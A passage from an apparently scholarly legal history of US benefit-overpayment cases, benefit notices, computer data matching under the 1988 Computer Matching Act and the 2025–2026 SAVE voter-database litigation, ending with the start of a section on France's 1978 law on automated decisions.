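Social Security paid benefits by computer, but the court record contains little evidence linking these overpayments to computer faults. Three of the Hawaii plaintiffs had reported earnings above the limit. The agency discovered Biner's overpayment through a check with her former employer, and nothing in the judgments shows that a computer made it. The "processing error" in Yamasaki's case could have come from a clerk or a program.

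Computers came up only briefly at oral argument in March 1979, when the case was still called *Califano v. Elliott*. One justice imagined a recipient whose cheque was $1,000 too large because the computer had "stripped its gears". The government's lawyer replied that many cases were like that and cited Biner's as similar, though he said it did not involve a computer error. Asked later whether the computers were becoming more accurate, he said, "Well, we hope so." The beneficiaries' lawyer agreed that most of his clients had suffered from "a computer error or a miscalculation" by the agency, without saying which.

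The ruling still matters for automated decisions because of how the Court divided the disputes. It treated the existence of an overpayment as mostly a matter of calculation, suitable for review on paper, and waiver as a judgement that required a meeting. The German government's 1973 test of a single possible result drew much the same line. The American version has a similar weakness, because a person can correct a calculation in writing only if the letter shows how the agency made it. The Ninth Circuit doubted that "processing error" was enough of an explanation, and the wording of benefit notices led to separate litigation.

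### Carrying out the ruling

Carrying out the ruling took several more years. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 94-4p* (1994) records that after June 1979 the agency applied the new notices and hearings to everyone overpaid under the insurance programs, and to its Black Lung benefits for miners. But people whose waiver requests were denied after a paper review still had to ask separately for a hearing. In July 1981 the federal court in Washington state ordered the agency to schedule hearings automatically. The agency began doing so in April 1983, almost eleven years after it had withheld Elliott's cheque.

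The agency rescinded its 1994 statement in 2008, although the instructions it updated in July 2023 still list court-ordered terms for notices and hearings (Social Security Administration, 2023). Courts have not always provided a remedy when the agency fails to follow the procedure. In *Jones v. Social Security Administration* (2005), the agency withheld a man's money before giving him a hearing, but a federal appeals court refused to order its return. His own admissions at a proper hearing afterwards had shown that he did not qualify for a waiver.

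### Netting and the size of the debt

A larger limit came from the way the agency calculates an overpayment. When it finds that it has paid someone too little in some months and too much in others, it subtracts one total from the other and treats only the difference as a debt. Recipients argued that this practice, called netting, let the agency recover part of an overpayment without offering a waiver hearing on that part. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Sullivan v. Everhart* (1990), a ruling that covered both the insurance programs and SSI.

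Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 92-7c* (1992), gives the example of a Mr A, who is entitled to $100 a month. The agency pays him $80 in January and $150 in February. It subtracts the $20 it owes him from the $50 he owes and asks for $30. Mr A can request a waiver only of the $30. Without netting, he could collect the missing $20 and ask the agency to forgive the full $50. If he qualified for a waiver, he would end up with $250 for the two months instead of $230. If the February cheque had been for $120, the errors would have cancelled out and there would have been no debt to hold a hearing about.

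Section 204 restricts "adjustment" and "recovery". The Court accepted the agency's view that these words mean reducing future payments and obtaining refunds, and that netting is only a step in calculating whether the agency has paid the wrong amount. Scalia called this reading permissible but not inevitable. He reasoned that netting past errors usually causes less hardship than cutting future cheques, and that keeping separate accounts for every month would be expensive. The hardship argument is plausible for someone like Mr A, whose errors fell in neighbouring months, but less convincing for a person who was underpaid for a year and later spent an overpayment in good faith. The recipients had also argued that netting violated due process, but the Supreme Court left this undecided because the appeals court had not considered it.

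Overpayments remained common decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs* (2024) reports estimated overpayments in fiscal year 2022 of $6.5 billion in the insurance programs, about 0.5% of what they paid out, and $4.6 billion in SSI, about 8%. The agency recovered $4.9 billion in fiscal year 2023 and ended that year with $23 billion uncollected.

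Computer matching finds many of these debts late. Entitlement can change every month, but most of the wage data the agency matches arrive quarterly or yearly, so an overpayment can grow for months before anyone notices. In 2024 the agency was setting up an exchange to receive the previous month's wage data from a payroll company, if the beneficiary agreed.

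## American benefit notices that recipients could not understand

After *Califano v. Yamasaki*, people who disputed the size of a debt depended heavily on the information in the agency's letter. Other claimants, in cases about doctors' bills, disability benefits and food stamps, were already asking courts whether a standard letter with no explanation of the result gave them the notice that due process requires. The courts disagreed.

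### Medicare forms and "Item 5 on back"

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for old and disabled people. Its voluntary Part B pays 80% of "reasonable" doctors' charges above a yearly deductible. Private insurers, called carriers, handle the claims under government contracts. In the 1970s, a patient who had paid a doctor sent the bill to the carrier, which sent back an "Explanation of Medicare Benefits" with any payment. A patient who disagreed could ask for a different carrier employee to review the papers. Congress guaranteed a full hearing only if at least $100 was in dispute, because some hearings over $5 and $10 claims had cost more than $100.

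In March 1977 the Gray Panthers, a national organisation of elderly people, and several patients sued to obtain hearings on smaller Medicare claims. The federal appeals court in Washington described the claims of one patient, Wilma Patino, in *Gray Panthers v. Schweiker* (1981). Patino had rheumatoid arthritis and needed 13 treatments at $10 each after she fell on ice. She first claimed for eleven, and the carrier approved seven in full but refused four because, it said, Medicare did not cover so many for her condition. She claimed separately for the other two, which the carrier approved at only $8.25 each, referring her to "Item 5 on back". This preprinted paragraph said that either her doctor usually charged less or most doctors in the area did. The carrier did not indicate which reason applied.

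Patino could not tell what she had to prove, because her doctor's bills to other patients would have rebutted one reason and evidence of local prices the other. The two forms were also hard to reconcile, since the carrier had treated the eighth to eleventh treatments as unnecessary and then accepted the twelfth and thirteenth. Her doctor wrote to defend the number of treatments, but the carrier did not change its decision, and she could not appeal further because only $32 was in dispute.

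The government initially won *Gray Panthers v. Califano* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in March 1979. The two sides had offered very different error rates. The patients pointed out that about half of the hearings on larger claims changed the result. The government divided all reversals by all denials, more than 15 million in 1976 alone, and got less than 0.1 per cent. The appeals court trusted neither figure because few people challenged a denial at all. It relied on its own judgement, supported by testimony to Congress and a survey that found the average recipient had not understood why the carrier refused the claim.

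The court ruled that patients must at least have access to the evidence behind a denial, a chance to respond and a meaningful explanation of the outcome. Without specific reasons, Judge Patricia Wald wrote, a hearing resembles "a scene from Kafka". The court did not require an oral hearing in every case, partly because a better notice might make one unnecessary.

The trial judge then ordered the government to use a notice that the Gray Panthers had proposed and to offer face-to-face hearings in every case, going back to March 1976. Meanwhile, the health department approved a new form of its own. In *Gray Panthers v. Schweiker* (1983), the D.C. Circuit thought this form might meet many due process requirements and sent it back for the trial judge to examine. It also told him to reconsider the hearings, because he had misread its first ruling. The courts in Washington were still dealing with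 the form in July 1984, more than seven years after the suit began.

Wald described standard forms with preprinted reasons, but she never said that a computer had produced them. The government said that most of the carriers' mistakes were coding or processing errors.

### Joseph David's letter

Joseph David began his case in a small claims court in Queens, New York, over bills for his wife's cancer treatment. The case grew into a class action for patients with disputed claims of $100 or more handled by the local carrier, Group Health Incorporated (GHI). In *David v. Heckler* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York considered the letter that patients received after GHI reviewed a claim.

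GHI told David that it had paid his claims correctly "to the doctors' new and old profiles". It did not explain what a profile was or what it considered a reasonable charge, although it had allowed only $472 of a $719 bill. Other patients had to notice the difference between a review by the "Medicare Department", which meant that a clerk had looked at the claim, and one by the "Medical Department", which meant that a doctor had.

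Edward Fry, a readability expert, testified that David's letter required roughly the reading ability of a college senior, or grade 16. He placed other letters at grades 12 and 14. About 48% of New Yorkers aged 65 or over had no more than an eighth-grade education, and adults typically read two to three grades below their years of schooling. Someone who left school after eighth grade would therefore read at about grade five or six, at least six grades below the letters Fry had assessed. The government objected that his formula exaggerated the difficulty by counting numerals and proper names. Judge Jack Weinstein replied that the letters would be too hard for most elderly New Yorkers even if those were excluded. Weinstein had evidence about actual recipients, while the drafters of Germany's 1976 rule on codes had relied on an imagined average one.

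Simpler words alone would not have let patients check a decision, because they also needed to know how GHI had classified the treatment and calculated the reasonable charge. A clerk chose the treatment code from a few words on a form from the doctor's office, and GHI did not tell patients in ordinary terms what treatment it had recorded. GHI also used a different method of calculation at each stage of David's claim. He had paid an anaesthetist $320, and GHI first allowed $208, then $225.88 on review and $265.60 after a hearing.

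In the first nine months of 1983, GHI changed its decision wholly or partly in the patient's favour in 14,796 of 21,154 reviews, or 70%. The government argued that people appeal only when the decision is wrong. Weinstein was not persuaded, because the government could have sampled the other decisions but had declined to. The 70% figure cannot be applied to all claims, but only about 3% went to review, so many mistakes could have gone undetected.

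Weinstein ordered the government to promptly provide understandable notices that explained the actual reason for a reduction, but he did not draft one himself. Because the sums were too small to pay for lawyers, he also ordered the defendants to give information, including internal studies, to Legal Services for the Elderly, the organisation that had represented the patients. It could return to court within two years if they refused. He rejected several other requests, including one for a computer database of past hearing decisions, noting, "Only stock paragraphs are computerized." His remark shows that a computer held standard text, but does not show whether the computer selected the paragraphs for any particular letter.

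### Stock paragraphs in disability denials

Three years earlier, in *Adams v. Harris* (1981), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, had accepted similar letters. The Social Security Administration had twice refused disability benefits to the claimants, who lived in Maryland. It composed the second refusal from a set of about 17 stock paragraphs.

Letcher Adams was a 55-year-old shipyard welder with a chronic lung condition. Officials recorded in his file that he could no longer do his usual arc welding but could still do some other work, including other kinds of welding. They did not tell him this. Instead, they sent a letter assuring him that they had thoroughly evaluated the evidence and reciting the legal definition of disability. If he had known the real reason, he could have asked his doctor whether his lung condition would allow him to weld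 boilers.

The court held, by two votes to one, that a notice need only tell people the outcome and give them a chance to object. Adams could next have an entirely new hearing before an administrative law judge, who hears appeals within the agency, and could see his file beforehand. The majority also feared that detailed reasons would mislead people without lawyers into answering only those points, when they still had to prove their whole case.

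Judge Harrison Winter, dissenting, cited a study that contradicted this fear. He noted that claimants won about half of the hearings, and that many asked for one just to learn why they had been refused. The agency had already written down its reasons and could have posted a copy. Winter called the stock paragraphs "computerized", but the majority did not mention computers.

By then Congress had largely settled the matter for disability claims. A law of June 1980 required refusals to contain "a statement of the case, in understandable language", with a discussion of the evidence and the reasons. The law, passed four months after the court had denied claimants this kind of explanation, took effect in July 1981. Weinstein later distinguished *Adams* because Medicare patients had no administrative law judge or court to turn to after the carrier's hearing, so they depended more on the letter.

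### A cut that applied to everyone

In 1981, Congress changed the calculation of food stamps, the vouchers that help poor households buy food. Officials had ignored 20% of a household's earnings and would now ignore only 18%. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) concerned the notice that the Massachusetts welfare department sent to more than 16,000 households. The department explained the new percentage and told them that the change would either reduce or end their benefits. It did not tell any household which would happen or what its new benefit would be. A trial judge and an appeals court found the notice inadequate, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two.

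The majority distinguished a finding about one person from a change in the law. If an official finds that a woman earned $500 last month, the finding may be wrong and she is well placed to correct it, so due process entitles her to notice and a hearing. If Congress lowers everyone's benefit, a hearing about her circumstances cannot change the new rule, and the legislative process satisfies due process. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and later a justice, told the U.S. Supreme Court that states had not needed any new information about any recipient to make the cut. The majority added that the case would be different if reductions depended on individual findings, and stressed that anyone who contacted the department had kept the old benefit until a hearing.

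Justice William Brennan objected that the department still had to apply the new percentage to each household's recorded earnings and knew that many of those records were out of date. More than two-thirds of the updates scheduled for one computer system had not yet been entered. In a sample of fewer than a third of the households, 585 had no recorded earnings and so should not have been affected, but the department had changed the benefits of 211 of them. The department's computer managers testified that individual notices were "not a problem" and might have taken "a few hours" of programming.

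The majority accepted that individual notices might have been feasible and sensible, but held that the law did not require them. It noted that none of the named claimants had identified an error caused by the new percentage. Brennan had the better argument about the facts, because applying one rule to 16,000 households still takes 16,000 calculations, and old wage data can make any of them wrong. The right to appeal was of limited use to people who could not see mistakes.

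Of these cases, *Atkins* has the clearest evidence that a computer changed people's benefits. The department told the Court that a computer had to recalculate each household's benefit to make the cut, but the notice gave none of the results.

### An inadequate and an adequate notice

Suppose a woman earned $500 a month until she lost her job in November, but the office has not yet entered the change. Her food stamps are worth $112 a month, and fall by $3 for every extra $10 of earnings that the office counts. An inadequate notice might read:

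> The law on earned income has changed. Your food stamps will be reduced or stopped. You may request a hearing.

An adequate one could be only a little longer:

> On 1 February your food stamps will go down from $112 to $109 a month. Our records show that you earn $500 a month. We used to ignore 20% of this and count $400. Under a new law we ignore 18% and count $410. If you do not earn $500, or think we made another mistake, tell us by 10 January. You will keep getting $112 until we decide your appeal.

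She would probably conclude from the first notice that Congress had cut her benefit and that she could do nothing about it. The second shows her that the office is counting wages she no longer receives. With no earnings, and ignoring other deductions, she should get $232, which is $120 more than before.

### Wrong rules in the software

Even the second notice may not reveal a mistake in the program's rules. If a programmer enters 15% instead of 18%, the computer counts $425 and cuts her stamps by $7.50. If the notice takes its wording from the same program, it will give 15% as the legal rate and the sums will add up, so she could detect the mistake only by checking the statute. If someone has written the wording separately and correctly, the 18% in the notice will not match the $425, and she can find the discrepancy by redoing the arithmetic.

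*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes mistakes of this kind in the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state used to decide claims for Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

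Citron argued that programmers who mistranslate the law in effect make new rules, without the public notice and comment normally required of agencies. This undermines the distinction in *Atkins*, because a wrong rule in the software applies to everyone, as a statute does, but no legislature has voted for it.

Better notices would have helped some people in Colorado. A cancer patient whose notice stated the income limit could have shown it to a lawyer, who would have found no such limit in the law. But an appeal would have corrected only her case. Citron therefore wanted agencies to test their systems, publish their source code and keep audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

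Errors in payment rules could go uncorrected even after officials found them. GHI had paid many surgical claims using a conversion factor, a dollar figure that turned a procedure's score into a price. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that GHI had invented the figure instead of deriving it from local charges, as federal rules required. Federal regional staff discovered this in 1974 and recommended a correction, but GHI did nothing, and the government kept rating its work satisfactory until 1980. Patients could not have known, because neither their letters nor their hearing files showed the calculation. The trial also revealed other long-standing errors, one of which ended only after a congressman pursued it persistently, and another only after a medical provider's representative did the same.

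## American data matching and the 1988 Act

In the American cases discussed so far, agencies worked mainly from their own files and from what claimants told them. From the 1970s they also compared those files with other bodies' records, such as payrolls and bank accounts, to find people who had left something out. This data matching exposed overpayments, but it also led officials to accuse people based on records those people had never seen.

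### How a match produces false hits

*Federal Government Information Technology: Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) describes how agencies ran a match. The report came from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Suppose a state wants to find welfare recipients whose savings exceed the legal limit. It obtains a tape of bank accounts, and its staff put the tape and the welfare roll into the same format. The computer then looks for an identifier that appears in both files. This is generally the Social Security number, sometimes combined with the first letters of the surname so that a mistyped number does not pair two strangers. If the bank balance in a matched pair is over the limit, the program adds the recipient's name to a list.

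Each name on the list is a hit. An official has to check by hand whether both records belong to the same person and whether that person has broken a rule. The agency should write to the recipient and cut the benefit only after that check.

A small error rate can fill such a list with innocent people. Of 100,000 people receiving the benefit, 1,000 might have too much in the bank. A match might find 900 of them but also wrongly list 1% of the other 99,000, because a clerk mistyped a number or an account belongs to a relative. The list would then contain 900 true hits and 990 false ones, so 52% of the people on it would be innocent. If only 200 people had too much in the bank and the error rates were the same, the match would produce 180 true hits and 998 false ones, and 85% of the people listed would be innocent.

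Massachusetts ran a match of this kind in 1982. It compared its welfare recipients with bank records and found about 600 people with accounts above the limit. About 160 of them received notices ending their benefits, and in more than 110 of those cases the information later proved wrong. Some of the Social Security numbers were inaccurate. Other accounts did belong to the recipients but held money in trust for burial expenses, so the match overstated what they could spend.

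Finding hits was cheap. In early testimony, GAO said its own matching program, SEEKER, had cost about $100,000 to develop. One project using SEEKER identified about $2 million in overpayments, of which the government had collected about $500,000. GAO found the cost of reviewing the hits much harder to assess. At an hour each, reviewing the 1,890 hits in the first example would take one official about a year, which gives a short-staffed agency a reason to skip the review.

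### The Privacy Act and Project Match

Congress had passed the Privacy Act in 1974, when most federal record systems were still on paper. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, traced the Act to 1960s proposals for a federal data centre that would have pooled agencies' files on individuals. The proposals caused a public outcry. The Act generally forbids an agency to share a record about someone without their written consent. It also requires agencies to keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly, and lets people see and correct their own files.

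The most important exception for matching was "routine use". An agency may disclose a record without consent for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected" if it has published that use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Neither Congress nor OMB, which oversaw the Act, explained what counted as compatible. By 1986 OTA was calling the exception a catch-all.

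The first big federal test of data matching came in November 1977, when Joseph Califano, the health and welfare secretary, announced Project Match. To find government employees who were claiming welfare fraudulently, his department would compare federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash welfare program for poor families. The project would cover 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia.

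Neither the Civil Service Commission nor the Defense Department wanted to hand over its payroll tapes. The Commission's general counsel pointed out that the Commission had not collected the data to detect welfare abuse. He also objected to disclosing information about particular employees when nothing yet suggested that they had broken the law. Both agencies eventually agreed to provide the tapes. The Commission reasoned that Califano's department could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway, and the Defense Department declared a new routine use.

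Officials then asked whether they had to tell the employees. The Justice Department argued against telling them because it regarded Project Match as a law enforcement program. Opponents replied that a law enforcement purpose was hard to reconcile with routine use, which must be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. Their objection had merit, since agencies collect payroll data to pay people. OMB told a member of Congress that compatibility was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

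By March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 employees who might not be entitled to welfare. It had also produced more information than officials could properly follow up, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of them had done anything wrong.

Government lawyers had found a justification for every transfer of records in Project Match. With an exception that could be read so broadly, the Privacy Act was unlikely to stop later projects. In 1988 a House committee knew of no match that the Act's limits on disclosure had prevented (Ortiz 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a study for the Congressional Research Service).

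### From guidelines to a statute

After Project Match, OMB wrote guidelines that let agencies disclose records for matching as a routine use. OTA found plenty of procedural guidance by 1986 but little or no follow-up. When GAO asked officials in the mid-1980s why they had run particular matches, it found "not much" documented evidence behind their decisions.

Congress wanted both to keep tax records confidential and to use them to check benefit claims. In *Tierney v. Schweiker* (1983), the Social Security Administration sought confidential tax information to check the income of people on Supplemental Security Income. Judge Abner Mikva found that none of the exceptions to tax confidentiality covered the request, and complained that Congress had spoken "with two separate minds". The next year, Congress passed the Deficit Reduction Act of 1984, which required the tax authorities to supply the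 information and states to run income checks for AFDC, food stamps and Medicaid. But before cutting benefits, agencies had to verify the tax data independently and give people a chance to contest the findings.

Politicians risked little by supporting data matching. In a 1979 survey, 87% of respondents thought the government was justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records.

Nobody knew how much matching went on, so OTA sent agencies a questionnaire. Fifteen departments and agencies reported 110 matching programs and 553 separate matches between 1980 and April 1985, with the number of matches nearly tripling from 1980 to 1984. They could say how many records they had compared, how many hits they had found and what share of hits they had verified for only a fifth of the matches. The share verified ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Of 37 agency units that ran matches, three reported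 analysing the costs and benefits beforehand and four afterwards. The replies were too few to establish whether matching saved money or how often it went wrong, but they showed that most agencies could not answer either question themselves.

OTA concluded that the Constitution and the Privacy Act, as the courts then read them, gave little protection to people whose records were matched. It gave Congress several options, including an independent data protection board. Congress instead made each agency supervise its own matches. The president signed the new law on 18 October 1988, nearly eleven years after Califano announced Project Match.

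### What the 1988 Act requires

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act. The 1988 Act covers computerised comparisons that check whether people qualify for federal benefit programs or help recover payments and debts under them, as well as comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. It excludes matches for research, most tax administration and criminal investigations that already have a named suspect. Ortiz explains that the Act regulates matches that other laws allow, but does not itself authorise any.

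Before a match begins, the Act requires the agency that supplies the records and the one that receives them to sign a written agreement. The agreement must set out the match's purpose and legal authority, the savings the agencies expect, the data they will compare and how they will verify the results. They must send it to two congressional committees at least 30 days before it takes effect, and anyone may ask for a copy. An agreement lasts at most 18 months but can be extended by a year.

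Every agency that takes part must also set up a Data Integrity Board to approve the agreements and review its matches each year. The agency's head appoints senior officials to the board. The agency's inspector general, who audits it internally and investigates fraud, also sits on the board but cannot chair it. The board may normally approve a match only if a cost-benefit analysis shows it is likely to pay for itself. The board can waive the analysis, and a match that a statute specifically requires does not need one for its first approval.

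Once the computer has produced its list, an agency may not stop or reduce a benefit, or issue a final refusal, because of a match until an official has independently verified the information. Where relevant, the official must confirm the amount of the asset or income, whether the person could actually use it, and when the person had it. Checking use would have shown that the burial accounts in Massachusetts were not available to spend, and checking dates would clear someone who earned wages in March and first claimed benefits in June.

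The agency must then tell the person what it has found and how to contest it. Under the original Act, it had to wait 30 days before cutting the benefit, or longer if the program's rules gave people more time.

Verification also helps the many people who never use their right to a hearing. In the first example, officials who checked properly would drop most of the 990 false hits before anyone received a letter.

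If a board rejected a match, the agencies involved could appeal to OMB, but the Act gave people whose records were to be matched no right to appeal an approval.

### The states' objections

The Act took effect in July 1989, but many agencies had trouble complying, so Congress extended the deadline for existing matches to January 1990. In May and June 1990, GAO telephoned officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia to ask about AFDC, food stamps and Medicaid. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) counted 29 jurisdictions that had adopted the 30-day notice for at least one of the three programs. Of the other 22, 13 had no immediate plans to adopt it.

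Many had ignored the verification rule too. Almost all of them used the Social Security Administration's files on the benefits it paid. Yet 23 did not independently check the file on insurance benefits and earnings, and 20 did not check the one on Supplemental Security Income. Another 14 checked the benefit amounts only when something made them suspicious.

Several states argued that the agency that sent the money must know how much it had sent. This is a reasonable argument about the amount, but a correct payment record can still be attached to the wrong person. GAO's 1979 audit had also shown that details of insurance benefits did not always reach the agency's own Supplemental Security Income system.

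Almost all the states thought 30 days' notice was too long. Federal rules for the three programs already required at least 10 days, and 21 states thought their existing procedures protected people well enough. If a family is receiving $300 a month to which it is no longer entitled, another 20 days of notice costs the state about $200, which it then has to try to recover. But if the hit is false, the family can use those 20 days to get a letter from the bank to disprove it.

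Some states also complained that the notice periods treated recipients unequally. A recipient who reported a pay rise herself could lose benefits after 10 days, while one whose rise was found through a match with federal data had 30 days. The objection was fair, but states could have solved the problem by giving everyone 30 days.

Twenty-six states put the total cost of the longer notice at $73.8 million, with individual estimates from $20,000 to $10.4 million. GAO considered the figures unreliable. Eleven of the states supplied neither a breakdown nor a method, and many of the estimates did not make clear whether the cost would recur every year.

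Some officials admitted they were holding off because they expected Congress to change the law, and in November 1990 it did. Boards could now waive independent verification for data that only identified people or stated what a federal agency had paid them, if the board was highly confident that the data were accurate. Agencies could also use a shorter notice period if a program's rules set one, so AFDC, food stamps and Medicaid could go back to 10 days. Agencies still had to verify other information, such as wages and bank balances.

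### Boards that approved every match

GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) next looked at the internal controls. It identified 71 matching programs at 14 federal agencies, operating under 447 agreements, and examined 277 of the agreements in depth.

*Computer-Matching* (Clarke and Dixon, 1994) summarised the results for readers in Australia, which had passed its own matching law in 1990. In 41% of cases, agencies had not tried to estimate the costs, the benefits or both. In the other 59%, the estimates left out reasonable costs and benefits and had little evidence behind them, and nobody had checked their accuracy after the match. GAO found no board that had refused a new match or permanently cancelled an existing one.

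GAO's findings make it unlikely that the boards were improving matches out of sight. GAO found no evidence that boards used the privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match, and the new procedures had not affected the most important step, the original decision to run one. Boards generally accepted whatever figures the agencies and states gave them. A lack of rejections alone would not show that the boards were failing, because agencies might drop weak proposals before the board sees them, or improve them after informal comments. The missing analyses do not prove illegality, because the Act allows waivers and exempts some matches at first.

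OMB gave agencies little help with cost-benefit analysis. In 1986 GAO had identified whose costs and benefits an analysis should count, including those of the agency, its clients and the general public. But OMB never told agencies how to calculate them, so agencies used very different methods and often omitted costs to anyone but themselves. In 1990 GAO also recommended that OMB develop uniform guidelines for states' data on income matches, but it later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

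Representative Gary Condit, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, said that most agencies had done "a lousy job" of complying. He doubted that agencies could police their own operations when those affected people's privacy. The 1993 findings support him. Board members worked for the agency that wanted the match and were appointed by its head, and nobody on the board represented the people whose records would be matched. The notice and verification rules had also met resistance, but an individual could cite those rules if an agency broke them.

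### The complaint from fraud investigators

Investigators made the opposite criticism, that the Act hindered legitimate work. In 2014, GAO reported that officials at six agencies found the review of agreements slow and costly, and the time allowed for matches too short. Staff of inspectors general at four agencies said that the long approval process and the need for a board's consent discouraged them from matching data at all. GAO also found that agencies applied the Act inconsistently, partly because OMB's guidance was unclear.

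This is consistent with the 1993 findings. A board can delay every match without refusing any, and an investigator who expects months of paperwork may never submit a proposal. The Act may therefore have prevented some matches, but probably those whose sponsors had the least time or staff, not necessarily those most likely to harm people. It is harder to know how many matches the Act deterred, and whether they would have saved money, because GAO's only evidence was what officials told it.

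Inspectors general also objected that their matches needed approval from a board of senior officials at the agencies they investigate. Congress exempted these matches in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Ortiz also lists exceptions for tax levies, certain savings programs and some Social Security matches involving prisoners. Another problem is that the 1988 Act does not apply to federal matches that involve non-government parties and their data.

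### Federal databases in 2025 and 2026

The dispute over matching agreements resumed in March 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove obstacles to using Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that checks people and companies before the government pays them. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* explains the order's premise, that more agencies would use the system if sharing data with it took less paperwork. OMB's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) set out the conditions in August. On 3 September, the Treasury secretary used a power in an existing statute on improper payments to authorise a four-year waiver of the matching-agreement requirement for these checks (Federal Register, 2025).

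The waiver applies to the subsection on agreements. The duties to verify a hit and notify the person are in the next subsection, so they still apply. But without an agreement, a Data Integrity Board has nothing to approve, and the agencies no longer have to agree in writing how they will verify the results. This may make it harder for outsiders to notice when an official breaks the verification rule.

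Pressure for more data sharing continued in 2026. In March, Trump created an anti-fraud task force by executive order. The order also promotes data sharing between federal agencies and the states, according to FedScoop's *Trump anti-fraud order eyes stronger data-sharing on federal programs* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) cites GAO's estimate that federal agencies lose $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud. A June bill in the U.S. House, the *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act* (2026), would require fraud checks before payment across the government.

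States and private groups took the disputes to court. In September 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia won a temporary order blocking the Agriculture Department's demand for sensitive data on people who receive food assistance. Bloomberg Law's *States Win Order Blocking USDA Demand for SNAP Recipients' Data* (2025) describes the case as part of a wave of suits over access to federal data by the administration and its Department of Government Efficiency.

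The case that went furthest concerned SAVE, a Homeland Security system that agencies have used since 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Until 2025 an official could look up only one person at a time, usually by an immigration number, so the system could not check most citizens born in the United States. In May 2025 the department connected SAVE to Social Security's master files and let states upload whole lists of voters, so that it now matched voter rolls against Social Security records.

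Social Security's citizenship data are a poor basis for such a match. Immigrants who become citizens need not tell the agency until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit, so its files can list a citizen as a foreigner for years. Homeland Security's internal reviews in July and September 2025 warned of inaccurate results and described the change as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the court case that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The true share of false hits may be higher, because some of the others may also have been citizens.

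Federal staff review some possible non-citizens by hand. If SAVE still does not confirm that a voter is a citizen, the standard agreement tells state officials to ask the voter for proof. Some citizens did not reply and lost their registrations. For benefits, the 1988 Act instead puts the burden on officials, who have to confirm the result of a match before taking a benefit away.

The League of Women Voters, its local branches and a privacy group sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026, Sooknanan set aside the expanded system. She held that checking voters was not a compatible routine use of Social Security's data, because the agency had collected it to administer benefits and authorise work. A court had now accepted much the same objection that the Civil Service Commission's lawyer had raised against Project Match. She also ruled that the agencies had broken the confidentiality rules of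 the Social Security Act, had acted arbitrarily, and had launched the system more than five months before publishing the notices that the Privacy Act required.

The 1988 Act played only a small part. The League of Women Voters, in its brief *LWV v. DHS* (2026), argued that the government had also broken the rules on matching programs. This was difficult to argue because the Act's definition refers to benefits and federal personnel and does not mention voters. Sooknanan left the claim undecided because she had enough other grounds. She did quote the Act's closing clause, under which nothing in the Act authorises a national data bank. But the clause does not forbid one, so it gives no protection if another statute authorises it.

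The government found such a statute in a 1996 immigration law, which provides that no official may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. After the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 4 September to suspend the ruling, the Department of Homeland Security relied on this law when it asked the Supreme Court to do so, in *DHS v. League of Women Voters* (2026). On 25 September the Supreme Court agreed, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), that the law "likely supersedes" limits on disclosure in other laws, and let the system operate during the appeal. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News, in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

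Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that the 1996 law stops officials and agencies from restricting the exchange, but that Congress itself had imposed this restriction. The majority called the distinction illusory, because a restriction has no effect until an official invokes it. On that reading, a later statute with a broad enough opening phrase can override the Privacy Act's limits without mentioning them. The majority accepted that one voter in the case, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, would probably have had to prove her citizenship again because Social Security's records were out of date. It treated this as enough injury for the case to proceed, but not as a reason to keep the system switched off.

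## France: the 1978 limit on automatic decisions

A French law of 6 January 1978 barred officials from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of a computer-produced profile. It restricted the decision itself, whereas the American Act of 1988 regulated the steps between a computer match and a decision. The scandal behind the French law concerned the linking of files, but the law's rule on decisions later spread across the European Union.

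### SAFARI in *Le Monde*

France's statistics institute, INSEE, gives everyone born in the country a number, which social security offices also use. In March 1970 its journal mentioned a project called SAFARI, short for "automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals". The project would have made this number the single identifier for all public files. With the same number in a tax file, a medical file and a police file, a computer could combine the three without comparing names and birth dates.

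The government already had expert advice on the dangers of such projects. According to Tricot (1975), the report of a commission the government later appointed, the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court, which also advises the government) had made suggestions in 1971, and the justice ministry had studied the matter in 1972. Ministers had not yet decided what to do about either.

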